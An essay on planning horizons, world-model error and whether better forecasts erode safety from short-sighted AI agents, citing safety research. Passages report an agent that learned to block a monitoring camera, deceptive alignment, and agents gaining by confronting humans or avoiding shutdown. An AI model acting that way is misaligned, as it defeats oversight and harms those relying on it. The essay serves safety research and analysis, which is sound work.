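# Whether Better World Models Undercut the Case for Short-Sighted AI Agents

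## Planning horizons, world models and the argument in five premises

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents predict what each available action would lead to and take the one with the best forecast. The planning horizon is how far ahead such an agent looks, and researchers call an agent with a very short horizon myopic, or short-sighted. A short horizon can be useful because forecasts come from an imperfect model of the world and their errors tend to grow with distance. An agent that relies on a bad distant forecast can do worse than one that ignores it. Some people who work on AI safety see another advantage in short horizons. An agent that gives the distant future no weight has less reason to gather power or deceive its operators for a later payoff. But models of the world keep improving, and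 better forecasts may remove the practical reason for short horizons. Agents may then plan further ahead and have more reason to seek power or deceive.

### A robot that predicts

Suppose a robot delivers parcels around a town and makes one decision a minute. Its *state* is everything that affects what happens next: its location, its battery charge and the parcels it carries. An *action* is a move it can make, such as driving a block north or docking at a charger. A *reward* is a number the designers chose to represent success, here 1 for every parcel the robot hands over and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for policies with a high total reward.

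The total needs a rule for time, since a parcel now and a parcel tomorrow may not count equally. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and each further minute of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by it. The robot then tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₃, for example, is the reward that arrives after three minutes' delay.

Suppose the battery is nearly flat. The robot can deliver one parcel in five minutes and then stand idle for the rest of the day, or it can charge first and deliver three parcels, after 35, 45 and 55 minutes. At γ = 0.9, the quick parcel is worth 0.59 and the three later ones together are worth 0.04, so the robot delivers the quick parcel and runs its battery flat. With the same town, battery and parcels but γ = 0.99, the values are 0.95 and 1.91, so the robot charges first.

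The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is a rough measure of how many steps count. It is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, and equals 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond this horizon still carry weight. At γ = 0.99, a parcel 100 minutes away keeps 37% of its weight, and over a third of the total weight lies even further away. Rewards after the immediate one drop out completely only when γ = 0.

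To compare charging with delivering, the robot needs some idea of what each leads to. In planning, a *world model* is a learned predictor of what happens next, given the current state and an action. Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their heads, and around 1990 Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined learning a model, planning with it and acting on the plan in a single loop. The term has since spread to video generators and much else. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is, and defines the term more broadly as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from state to state, built with finite computing resources.

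A planner can simulate a stretch of the future, called a *rollout*, by feeding each predicted state back into the model with another action. Every step after the first starts from a prediction rather than an observation, so early mistakes carry over into later steps, a problem known as compounding error.

No robot can simulate forever, and a *value function* spares it the attempt. This is a learned estimate of all the discounted reward still to come from a given state. A common way to learn one needs no simulation at all. After each real move, the learning algorithm shifts its estimate for the state just left towards the reward received plus γ times its estimate for the new state. Over many days the worth of a charged battery spreads backwards, from the deliveries it makes possible to the charger, and from the charger to the streets that lead there. A planner with both tools might simulate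 three steps and let the value function V stand in for the rest:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃)

where s₃ is the state that the model predicts after three steps.

### Four quantities called "horizon"

| Quantity | What it measures | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation horizon | How far ahead results count in the objective that judges the agent | The firm counts parcels over a month |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead the agent looks when it chooses an action | The next 100 minutes or so |
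| Rollout length | How many steps the agent simulates before it cuts the simulation off | 5 minutes |
| Reliable prediction horizon | How many steps the model's predictions stay within a stated error tolerance | 20 minutes, for its position to within a block |

The distinction between evaluation and planning horizons comes from Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. In their account, the evaluation horizon is part of the problem, so nobody may change it to make the agent look better. The planning horizon is a setting of the algorithm that affects which policy it produces, and it need not match the evaluation horizon. Their experiments keep the evaluation discount factor at 0.99 and try smaller ones for planning. The delivery firm can likewise keep counting parcels by the month but give the planner γ = 0.9, because that delivers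 more parcels.

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) introduces γ both as part of the learning objective and as the number that controls the planning horizon. A reader who learns only that an agent has γ = 0.9 therefore cannot tell whether its designers are indifferent to the later future or merely distrust their forecasts of it.

Working systems use short rollouts. According to *HaM-World* (2026), which introduces a world model for control tasks, the well-known planning agent TD-MPC2 uses three-step rollouts in its official settings. DreamerV3, another widely used agent, simulates 15 steps, but only during training; when it acts, a learned policy picks the action without any search. Planners can use short rollouts because they simulate a few moves, carry out only the first, observe the result and plan again.

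An agent with short rollouts can still be far-sighted. If the robot's rollouts were cut to a single minute and it had a value function with γ = 0.99, its rollout length would be 1 but its planning horizon would be about 100 minutes. At a junction, it would simulate a minute's drive towards the charger and a minute's drive towards the customer, then compare the values of the two resulting states. Neither simulation would include a later delivery, but the robot would still turn towards the charger because the value of being there already accounts for the afternoon's deliveries. If the value function were exact, looking one step ahead would be enough to pick the best action for the long run.

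In the reverse case, the robot has an excellent model that forecasts traffic, roadworks and battery wear for years, but its reward covers only the parcels it delivers today. The model predicts that hard driving will ruin the battery by spring. The robot drives hard anyway, because its reward doesn't count anything that happens in spring. This robot is short-sighted, however long its reliable prediction horizon. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about agents trained at γ = 0, which may know how to set up a later reward but still have no reason to do it.

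Whether an agent rewarded "only for today" plans ahead depends more on what the reward measures than on when it arrives. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an AI that adds features to software and receives a score from a human judge after each one. The judge scores a feature by guessing how many users it will eventually bring in. The AI is rewarded immediately, but it earns the reward by working out long-run consequences and aiming at them. Similarly, if the robot's evening score included an inspector's opinion of how long the battery will last, the robot's forecasts for spring would matter again.

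### Two kinds of myopia

An agent can be short-sighted, then, for two unrelated reasons.

*Myopia from model error* is a short planning horizon that designers adopt because distant predictions are unreliable, even though the objective may extend much further. An experiment in *HaM-World* illustrates this by changing only how many steps the planner simulated, with the trained models left as they were. The best number was between 6 and 14 on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's usual six. An older and cruder form of the practice is found outside the laboratory, where Lefebvre and Durand observe that practitioners with little data tend to set up real problems so that the agent considers only the immediate reward.

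*Myopia of the objective* means that an agent's objective gives no weight to results beyond a short period, however well the agent can predict them. Writers disagree about how short the period has to be. For Farquhar and colleagues it is one step. Dakara and abramdemski, in a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, call an agent perfectly myopic if it optimises solely for the current query or task. *Non-myopia stories* sets the limit at the end of the current training episode, which for the robot might be a whole working day and include hours of planning. *Open Problems with Myopia*, another forum essay, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and warns that the first may not produce the second.

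A perfect world model would affect the two kinds of short-sightedness differently. A robot that looked ten minutes ahead only because its forecasts were poor would now have good reason to look further, but one whose objective stops at midnight would have no more reason to plan for next week than it had before.

Safety researchers took up myopia because so many of the behaviours they fear involve giving up reward now to get more later. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates deception with a button that earns an agent 1 point in this episode and loses it 10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press the button makes the same trade as an AI that behaves well under observation in order to misbehave afterwards. The goal is therefore an agent that reliably presses the button. Farquhar and colleagues built a less abstract case, a small grid world in which an agent earns reward for moving a block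 while monitored by a camera. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to block the camera, which earns nothing by itself, so that it could then score twice.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines deceptive alignment, the risk that most concerns its authors, as occurring when a system pursues a long-horizon goal that its developers do not want, knows that they do not want it, and deliberately disempowers humans to achieve it. A system without a long-horizon goal does not meet this definition, which is why there are proposals to train agents with short-sighted objectives. There is also a hope that poor forecasts already force agents to look only a short way ahead, which might provide some of the safety without such training.

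### The argument

The case against relying on that cheaper hope has five premises.

1. Errors in the world model make long plans unreliable, and so justify a short planning horizon.
2. The justified horizon lengthens as the model improves.
3. World models are improving in the way that matters.
4. Agents will plan as far ahead as their models justify.
5. Planning further ahead brings long-horizon incentives, meaning reasons to accept a cost now for a later advantage such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

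Therefore, protection that rests on model error is temporary.

Premises 1 and 2 concern what best serves the objective. Both appear in Jiang and colleagues, who argue that an agent that must estimate its model from data can find a better policy by planning over a shorter horizon than the one it is evaluated on, and that the best planning horizon grows with the amount of data. It cannot grow past the evaluation horizon, because a firm that judges its robot by today's parcels, for example, gains nothing from having it plan for next year, however accurate the forecast.

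The third premise requires world models to improve "in the way that matters", which means getting better at long predictions that depend on the agent's own actions. A model can get better at predicting the next minute, or at producing lifelike video, without getting better at predicting what happens forty minutes after the robot turns left. The Shanghai team notes that a video generator may produce strikingly realistic futures and still be an unreliable simulator for control.

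Premise 4 moves from what a model would justify to what engineers build and what training produces. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* judges it very likely that planning while a system runs, as opposed to during its training, will arise as capabilities increase. Planning further ahead also takes longer, and in the *HaM-World* experiment, planning 20 steps ahead took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long as planning the usual six. For the premise to hold, the benefits of a longer horizon must justify this kind of extra time, or the extra time must shrink.

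Premise 5 connects performance to danger. A robot that looks ten minutes ahead has no use for a second charger. One that looks a month ahead might find that it can move more parcels by occupying both chargers, or by staying out of reach on the day its operators plan to switch it off. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) formalizes this idea. In its model, a misaligned agent gains by confronting humans if its discount factor is above a critical value, but not if it is below. That value depends on the cost of the confrontation and the probability that humans shut the agent down.

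In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what an AI needs before it will seek power in the dangerous way. It must plan with a world model good enough to show what power would be useful for, and it must care about consequences over a period long enough to gain the power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack its way to extra computers, even if they would help. Carlsmith treats these as separate requirements, listing the planning under agency and the time horizon under motivation. A better world model bears on the planning. Premise 5 requires that it also make the AI care about long-term consequences, or that the AI's objective already covered them from the start.

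## Why an inaccurate model favours a shorter horizon, and how the best horizon grows with data

Premises 1 and 2 rest mainly on the paper in which Jiang and colleagues separated the planning horizon from the evaluation horizon. The agent they study first collects data and builds a world model by counting. If a left turn led to the station on four tries out of five, the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.8. The agent then uses some discount factor γ to work out which policy would be best if the model were exactly right, and follows that policy in the real world.

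The *planning loss* is the gap between the score of the best possible policy and the score of the policy the agent follows. Both scores come from running the policy in the real world, and both use the evaluation discount factor, whatever γ the agent planned with. The gap can depend on where the agent starts, so the definition uses the starting state where the gap is largest. If the best policy would earn the delivery robot 60 from the depot, the robot's own policy earns 52, and no other starting state has a larger gap, the planning loss is 8.

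With a perfect model, the robot could plan with the evaluation discount factor and have zero loss, so a shorter horizon would only save computing time. A shorter horizon can also reduce the loss when the model is imperfect.

### Overfitting to a faulty model

Suppose the robot has tried a shortcut twice and got through both times, although roadworks close it one day in three. There is a 44% chance of this happening, and the model then predicts that the street never closes. At γ = 0 the error is harmless, because the robot takes whichever action gives the highest reward this minute and ignores predictions about where actions lead. At γ = 0.99, however, the robot may plan its whole afternoon around the shortcut.

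Jiang and colleagues hold the rewards fixed, let the transition probabilities (the chances that an action leads from one state to another) take every possible value, and count the policies that would be optimal in at least one of the resulting worlds. The planner could end up with any of these policies, depending on its data. At γ = 0 there is only one, unless two actions tie for the highest immediate reward. The count never falls as γ rises. If some states give higher rewards than others, it reaches at least |A|^(|S|−2) for γ close enough to 1, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

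The proof that the number of policies that can be optimal never falls as γ rises relies on slowing the world down. If a policy is optimal in some world at γ = 0.9, it is also optimal at γ = 0.99 in a slowed version of that world, where each action takes effect with probability 1/11 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. This is because every policy is worth exactly ten times as much in the slowed world at 0.99 as in the original at 0.9. Any policy that can be optimal at 0.9 can therefore also be optimal at 0.99.

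The argument that the count gets large uses a world with two places that the agent can never leave, one of which gives more reward per step than the other. Almost any policy becomes optimal if the world sends the agent to the better place when it follows that policy and to the worse one when it deviates. If γ is high enough, the difference in reward between the two places outweighs any reward the agent could collect on the way.

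A planner is more likely to choose a bad policy when it has many candidates. A policy's value in the model is its true value plus an error, and the planner picks the policy with the highest total. Among hundreds of candidates, several will look good mainly because of a lucky error, and the planner may well pick one of them. This is overfitting, as when a curve with too many adjustable parameters follows the noise in its data. In simulations with 2, 5, 10 or 20 samples of each state-action pair, a higher γ always gave policies that did better in the model. As γ increased, the policies' performance in the real problem improved at first and then got worse, and with more samples the decline began at a higher γ.

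### The bound and its two terms

The paper's Theorem 2 puts a ceiling on the planning loss. Write H for the evaluation horizon and h for the planning horizon, both as effective horizons, so that h = 1/(1−γ). Rewards lie between 0 and R and the agent knows them exactly. It has seen n samples of what follows each action in each state. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ (H − h)R + 2h²R · √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

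where |Π| is the number of candidate policies at the chosen γ.

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it falls to zero as h approaches H. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with h and shrinks as data accumulate. The sum is usually smallest at an intermediate h, and that h increases with more data.

A policy that collects at most R per step is worth at most HR under the evaluation discount factor and at most hR under the planner's. Switching between them can therefore change its value by at most (H − h)R, which is the first term.

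The second term comes from errors in the model's estimates of policy values. The planner goes wrong when the model undervalues the truly best policy, overvalues a worse one, or does both, so the loss can't exceed twice the largest error in any candidate's value. That error comes from mistakes about single steps. A mistake about one step can recur at every later step of a plan, and the discounted sum is up to h times the original mistake. The single-step mistake is the error in an average of n samples, each between 0 and hR. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits this error to roughly hR/√n. The logarithm appears because the guarantee has to cover every state, action and candidate policy at once.

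So one factor of h comes from the amount of reward at stake and the other from the accumulation of errors. Jiang and colleagues present the policy count as the new part of their bound, but it has little numerical effect because it sits inside a logarithm and a square root. With ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, going from one candidate policy to all 1,024 raises the second term by 43%, while going from h = 1 to h = 100 multiplies it by 10,000.

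Another theorem drops the assumption that the agent knows the rewards. It replaces the policy count with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise. The paper shows by simulation that this complexity rises with γ, but leaves a proof to later work.

### How much data a longer horizon takes

For an example, let the largest reward be 1 and the evaluation horizon 100 steps, so that no policy can score more than 100. Keep the ten states, the two actions and δ = 0.05, and count all 1,024 policies as candidates whatever the value of γ. The bound becomes

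100 − h + 2ch², where c ≈ 2.61/√n.

It is smallest where its slope, −1 + 4ch, equals zero, which gives h = 1/(4c), or about √n/10.4.

| Samples of each state-action pair | Planning horizon with the lowest bound | Lowest bound on the loss | Bound when planning 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 98.5 | 1,650 |
| 10,900 | 10 | 95 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 85 | 165 |
| 1,090,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
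| 10,000,000 | 100 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

About 10,900 samples of each pair justify a horizon of 10 steps, and about 1.09 million justify 100. The horizon grows with the square root of the data, so making it ten times as long takes a hundred times as much data.

In the last row, the formula √n/10.4 would give a horizon of about 300. The best choice is still 100, because the theorem only covers planning horizons up to the evaluation horizon, which is 100. The best planning horizon therefore grows with data only until it reaches the evaluation horizon. If the designers had judged this agent over 10 steps, its best horizon would have reached that limit at 10,900 samples, and the next million samples would have improved its plans without lengthening them.

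The numbers mean little. A guarantee that the agent will lose no more than 95 points out of a possible 100 is close to no guarantee, and a ceiling of 500 guarantees nothing. The shape is more informative, because it shows a best horizon in the middle that moves outward with data and has a limit. Even the square root deserves some caution, since the horizon that minimises a ceiling on the loss may not minimise the loss itself. Lefebvre and Durand call such bounds loose because they ignore the structure of the problem.

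### What happened on random problems

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Every action could lead to five of the ten states, with random probabilities. The agent received 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories, each made up of ten random moves from a random starting state. For each problem and each amount of data, the researchers drew 1,000 datasets, planned with eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and recorded which value gave the lowest loss.

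The best γ rose with the amount of data, on average and in nearly every problem. But the average best γ stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. A γ of 0.65 gives an effective horizon of just under three steps, compared with an evaluation horizon of 100.

These averages probably make the useful horizon look shorter than it was. Different values of γ often produce the same policy, and ties for the lowest loss were broken at random. With a perfect model, every γ above some point would tie, and the average would still settle below 0.99. However, long horizons still did harm when data were scarce. In a separate comparison on 10,000 random problems, a fixed γ of 0.99 gave relatively large losses with few trajectories, as did a fixed γ of 0.3 with many.

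The experiments also show how pessimistic the bound is. Fifty trajectories of ten moves give about 25 samples of each state-action pair, but under the formula in the worked example, γ stays at 0 until the agent has about 109 samples of each pair. In practice, agents can look further ahead than the theorem guarantees, and they can start doing so with less data.

A second experiment gave the planner a perfect simulator of RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover moves around a map and decides which rocks are worth collecting. There were far too many possible situations to work through them all, so the planner used UCT, a search method that simulates many random futures from the current state and builds a tree of the results. A finite sample of futures is in effect an inaccurate model, even though each future comes from a perfect simulator.

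The planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories at each decision, with a maximum length that varied up to 20 steps. An intermediate length always earned the most reward, and this best length increased with the number of trajectories. Episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps, so even the longest plans covered only a small part of each episode. The world model was the same whatever the number of trajectories, which suggests that more computation alone can lengthen the best horizon.

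Cross-validation can find a good γ without anyone knowing the best value in advance. The authors tested this by splitting the data into three parts, taking turns using some to build a model and the rest to test the resulting policy, and keeping the γ whose policies did best on average. The loss was close to that of the best fixed γ at every amount of data. A company that tuned its agents this way would lengthen their horizons as its data grew, perhaps without anyone deciding that the agents should become more far-sighted. With small datasets, however, a model built from a few test samples can contain too little randomness and make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

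### Data from other problems

In all the work above, the agent learned each problem from scratch. But a robot that had worked in fourteen towns would already know a good deal about traffic lights and batteries when it reached the fifteenth. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) gave an agent 15 related problems in a row, with only five samples of each state-action pair per problem. The problems had the same states, actions and rewards, but their transition probabilities varied around a common average.

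For each new problem, the agent mixed two estimates of the transition probabilities. One was the average over all earlier problems and the other came from the five new samples. The weight on the shared average was

1 / (1 + σ²m(1 + 1/t))

where m is the number of samples per pair, t is the number of the current problem in the sequence, and σ measures how far the problems stray from their common average. If they are identical, σ is zero and the shared average gets all the weight. The more they differ, or the more new samples there are, the more the agent relies on what it has seen in the current problem. In one version the agent also estimated σ as it went along.

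When the problems were closely related, the best γ, averaged over 100 runs, rose from below 0.5 to above 0.7. The effective horizon therefore grew from under two steps to over three, even though the agent never had more than five samples per pair from the current problem. When the problems were loosely related, there was little to transfer, and the best γ stayed around 0.5.

The mathematics also supports this. When the problems are identical, the paper's bound depends on the total number of samples, so 15 problems with five samples each count as 75 samples. By the square-root rule, that would allow a horizon nearly four times as long as five samples would. Premise 2 therefore doesn't require much data from the job at hand, because anything that makes the model more accurate, including experience from elsewhere, can lengthen the horizon.

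Khetarpal and colleagues also tried two schedules that raise γ as problems accumulate. Both did better than planning with γ = 0.99 from the start, and both came close to the results of choosing the best γ for each problem with hindsight. One of them, adapted from earlier work by Dong and colleagues, sets the planning horizon to the fifth root of a measure of accumulated experience. Under that rule, a horizon ten times as long needs 100,000 times the experience, compared with 100 times under the square-root rule. The schedule is a rule of thumb that worked over 15 small problems, and the paper doesn't show that it gives the true rate. But with two such different rules, it is very uncertain how much more data a longer horizon needs, even in the simplest setting.

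### Restraining a planner without shortening its horizon

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the random-problem experiment and got the same U-shaped curves of loss against γ, with the lowest point moving to higher γ as data increased. The original paper had left open whether the number of candidate policies rises gradually with γ or jumps at some value, which would make γ a crude control. They found that it rose gradually on random problems. When they computed the bound for these problems, it favoured planning at the full evaluation horizon once there were more than about 900,000 samples, close to the 1.09 million in the worked example.

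Their main contribution complicates Premise 1. They prove that any restriction on the set of policies has the same two effects. A smaller set may exclude the best policy, but it also contains fewer policies that the model can badly misjudge. Lowering γ is one such restriction, and they tried two others.

The first was to plan as if the agent would sometimes act at random. A policy that has to work despite random moves can't depend on every detail of the model. The results nearly mirrored the curves for γ. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the model improved. The authors suspected that this method might work partly by shortening the effective horizon, since a string of random moves makes distant states harder to predict and gives them less weight.

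The second was to limit the size of the policy itself. They tested this on Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land gently in a target area. They collected 40,000 episodes of 200 steps and trained a neural network on them as a world model. Then they trained policies inside that model, using networks with 1 to 2,000 hidden units. Larger policies kept doing better in the model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the actual environment.

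Model error is therefore a reason to stop an agent from exploiting its model too closely, and a short horizon is only one way to do so. A team with a mediocre model and a long-term objective could keep γ at 0.99 and use a smaller policy network instead. Model error would then not make the agent short-sighted, so even before anyone improves the forecasts, there is less reason to hope that poor ones provide some safety.

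### Agents that can't see everything

So far the agent has always known which state it is in. Most real agents don't, and Lefebvre and Durand argue that this favours shorter horizons. Their analysis uses the classic result that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell discount factor, a value of γ above which the best policy stops changing. Even with a perfect model, an agent gains nothing by planning with a higher γ, so the best horizon may stop growing well before it reaches the evaluation horizon.

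They generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and merged the states into fewer observations, from ten down to one. The agent could use only its latest observation. The typical Blackwell discount factor fell as the number of observations fell, and with a single observation, γ = 0 did as well as any other discount factor. For example, a robot whose camera always reports "street" can't tell whether its last move brought it closer to the charger, so planning a route doesn't help.

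More data would not have changed this result. These discount factors were calculated from the exact probabilities of each merged problem, so there was no estimation error to remove. Better sensors or a memory might lengthen the horizon.

They also trained 150 agents on CartPole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. They used PPO, a common learning algorithm that has no world model, and added random noise to the sensor readings. Without noise, the largest discount factor they tried, 0.98, gave the best results. With moderate noise, smaller discount factors could do better. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task at any discount factor.

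An agent that remembers what it has seen may instead need a longer horizon when the information it lacks takes several steps to collect, because the benefit of collecting it comes later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that maximises only reward with one that also values information for its own sake. At γ = 0.9 the two behaved identically on a diagnosis task and a gambling task, because discounting gave too little weight to the later benefits of making enough observations. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking agent succeeded 7 percentage points more often on the diagnosis task and 22 points more often on the gambling task. On a third task, which offered only one kind of observation, both succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ.

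Even when an agent sees everything, how much it loses by planning over a short horizon depends on the structure of the problem. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) derives limits on this loss for agents with accurate models. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical form of the decision problems in this section.) One such property is how much the choice of action affects which state comes next. If it has no effect, an agent can plan with γ = 0 and lose nothing. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose suggestions today don't affect how well tomorrow's do. An agent that could gather resources or avoid being switched off faces a very different problem, because its actions have lasting effects. An agent with a short horizon is likely to lose the most in problems like this,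 and designers will have the strongest reason to lengthen the horizon there.

### From tables to neural networks

Nearly all of these results come from problems small enough for the agent to keep a table with an entry for every state and action. The delivery robot would face a million states in a town with 1,000 junctions, 100 levels of battery charge and 10 possible loads. With four actions in each state, sampling every pair 10,900 times would take more than 40 billion one-minute observations, or about 80,000 years. The theorem would require far more samples, because the number of possible policies is so much larger. Working systems avoid this by using neural networks, which generalise from states they have seen to similar ones they haven't. Khetarpal and colleagues say that extending their guarantees to such models is an open problem. They also assume that a simulator gives the agent independent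 samples at the start of each task and that the family of tasks doesn't change over time.

Some evidence for Premise 1 comes from neural world models rather than tables. Lunar Lander involved one, and so did the experiment in *HaM-World* in which planning too far ahead usually made results worse. But every model in the *HaM-World* experiment was tested after 100,000 training steps, so it doesn't show whether the best horizon would have changed with more training.

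Premise 2 is harder to apply to neural models, because their accuracy is not a single quantity that rises with n. In a tabular model, more samples improve every estimate, which directly allows longer plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of a recent neural world model on a navigation task, compared three trained versions and found that the one with the best one-step predictions was the worst at long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how much past context they received, and three versions are too few to tell whether one-step accuracy or context explains the difference in planning.

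## How fast prediction errors grow, and how many steps a better model adds

How far ahead a world model can predict depends on more than its one-step accuracy, because some systems shrink earlier errors and others magnify them. When the delivery robot rolls into a funnel-shaped charging dock, the walls push it towards the middle, so a small error about its starting position soon shrinks. Errors in predicting how much charge the robot uses each minute add up. In traffic, a small timing error can become a large one, because a robot that reaches a crossing one second late may have to wait out a red light.

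### The error after H steps

Let ε be the new error that the model adds at each step, and L the factor by which each step multiplies the error already there. If the robot knows its starting state exactly, the error after one step is ε. After two steps it is εL + ε, and after three it is εL² + εL + ε. After H steps it is

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply Hε when L = 1. Suppose the predictions are useful until the error reaches 1, which for the robot might mean one block. Setting the formula equal to 1 and solving for H gives the reliable prediction horizon.

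| Error added per step (ε) | L = 1.1 | L = 1 | L = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 steps | 100 steps | No limit; error stays below 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 48 steps | 1,000 steps | No limit; error stays below 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 72 steps | 10,000 steps | No limit; error stays below 0.001 |

At L = 1.1, making the model ten times as accurate adds at most about 24 steps. Extending the horizon from 25 steps to 100 requires a per-step error about 1,400 times smaller. At L = 1, a per-step error four times smaller makes the horizon four times as long. At L = 0.9, earlier errors shrink as new ones are added, and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L). Even the worst of the three models can then predict any number of steps within the tolerance, so a more accurate model adds no steps.

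The square-root rule from Jiang and colleagues' bound corresponds to L = 1, because mistakes about probabilities add up from step to step but don't multiply. At L = 1.1, a hundred times the data would still make the one-step error ten times smaller but would add only 24 steps. The total error over a plan also grows faster than the error at its last step. At L = 1, the total is ε + 2ε + … + Hε, or about H²ε/2. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this horizon-squared growth a major issue in learning models.

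The formula assumes that every error pushes in the same direction. Independent errors in random directions partly cancel, so the three horizons at L = 1 become 10,000, a million and 100 million steps. At L = 1.1 they become about 40, 64 and 88 steps. These horizons are all longer than before, but at L = 1.1 a tenfold improvement still adds only 24 steps.

### Does the model or the world set L?

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the formula for learned models. They use the *Lipschitz constant*, which is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. To cover random systems, they measure error by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move probability, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. If the model's one-step error is at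 most ε in every state and for every action, its error after H steps of a fixed action sequence is at most

ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^(H−1))

where K is the smaller of the model's Lipschitz constant and the world's.

The proof compares the full simulation with a mixed prediction, in which the world runs for H − 1 steps and the model predicts only the last one. The mixed prediction is within ε of the truth. It differs from the full simulation by at most the model's Lipschitz constant times the error after H − 1 steps, because both use the model for the last step but start that step from different states. The error after H steps is therefore at most the sum of these two gaps, and applying this bound repeatedly gives the formula. If the model instead runs for the first H − 1 steps and the world takes the last, the same argument gives a bound with the world's Lipschitz constant, so the formula can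 use the smaller of the two constants.

In an unstable world, a model that never magnifies the distance between two states can't be accurate everywhere. Suppose the world moves two states from a distance d to 1.1d, while the model brings them to within 0.9d. The model must misplace at least one of them by 0.1d or more, so the theorem still holds, but with a larger ε. Asadi and colleagues report that limiting the constant during training can help, presumably because an unrestricted network may magnify errors more than the world does.

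The bound can also be very pessimistic, because the Lipschitz constant is set by the worst pair of states. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a grid of cells, where the constant is 2 because a wall can stop one of two neighbours while the other moves away. At ε = 0.01, the guarantee covers only six steps, even though most pairs of positions never separate this way.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, found an even larger gap between the worst case and the usual one. They trained world models on networks of 50 linked nodes, arranged in seven ways, and used each model and its network to estimate how much a step could magnify errors. The estimates ran from 8.7 for a chain to 225 for a network with every node linked to every other. Yet the typical error hardly changed between 4 and 32 steps on any of the networks, and the network with the highest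 estimate had the smallest error at 32 steps. Some runs did diverge, including all three on a network with a few highly connected hubs. A high worst-case L seems to be a poor guide to how quickly errors will grow.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) ran a more direct test in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* by changing the system and measuring how the predictions changed. They simulated simple systems with three state variables and set their eigenvalues, which determine whether a disturbance eventually grows or dies away. They trained neural networks on 100 trajectories and tested them on another 100. When the eigenvalues were well below 1, the error soon levelled off. As they approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the predictions diverged too fast to plot. Across these systems and several simulated robots, they concluded that the system's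 own dynamics had the largest effect on the size and shape of the error.

Discounting can keep growing errors from dominating a plan. In Song and Cai's bound on the reward lost through bad planning, the part due to simulation error grows faster than linearly with the horizon if γL, the discount factor times the per-step error growth factor, is above 1. If L = 1.1, γL is 0.99 when γ = 0.9 and about 1.09 when γ = 0.99. A more accurate model lowers the loss at any given horizon but does not change this threshold.

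### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that a system can be unpredictable without any randomness. He studied simple equations for a convecting fluid, in which slightly different starting states could develop into considerably different ones. Such a system is *chaotic*, meaning that small differences between states grow, while the state itself stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating pattern.

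The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, measures the average rate of this growth. Two states that start a tiny distance d₀ apart are about d₀e^(λt) apart after time t, until the gap is as large as the system allows. A positive λ indicates chaos. If the gap grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, λ = 0.095 and the gap doubles about every seven steps.

Even a perfect model's prediction errors grow if the agent can't measure the starting state exactly. An initial error e₀ becomes e₀L^H after H steps, so measuring the state ten times as accurately adds (ln 10)/λ steps to the reliable prediction horizon, where λ = ln L. This is about 3.3 times as long as errors take to double. For a weather forecast, the gain is about 17 days if errors double every five days, and just over three days if they double every day.

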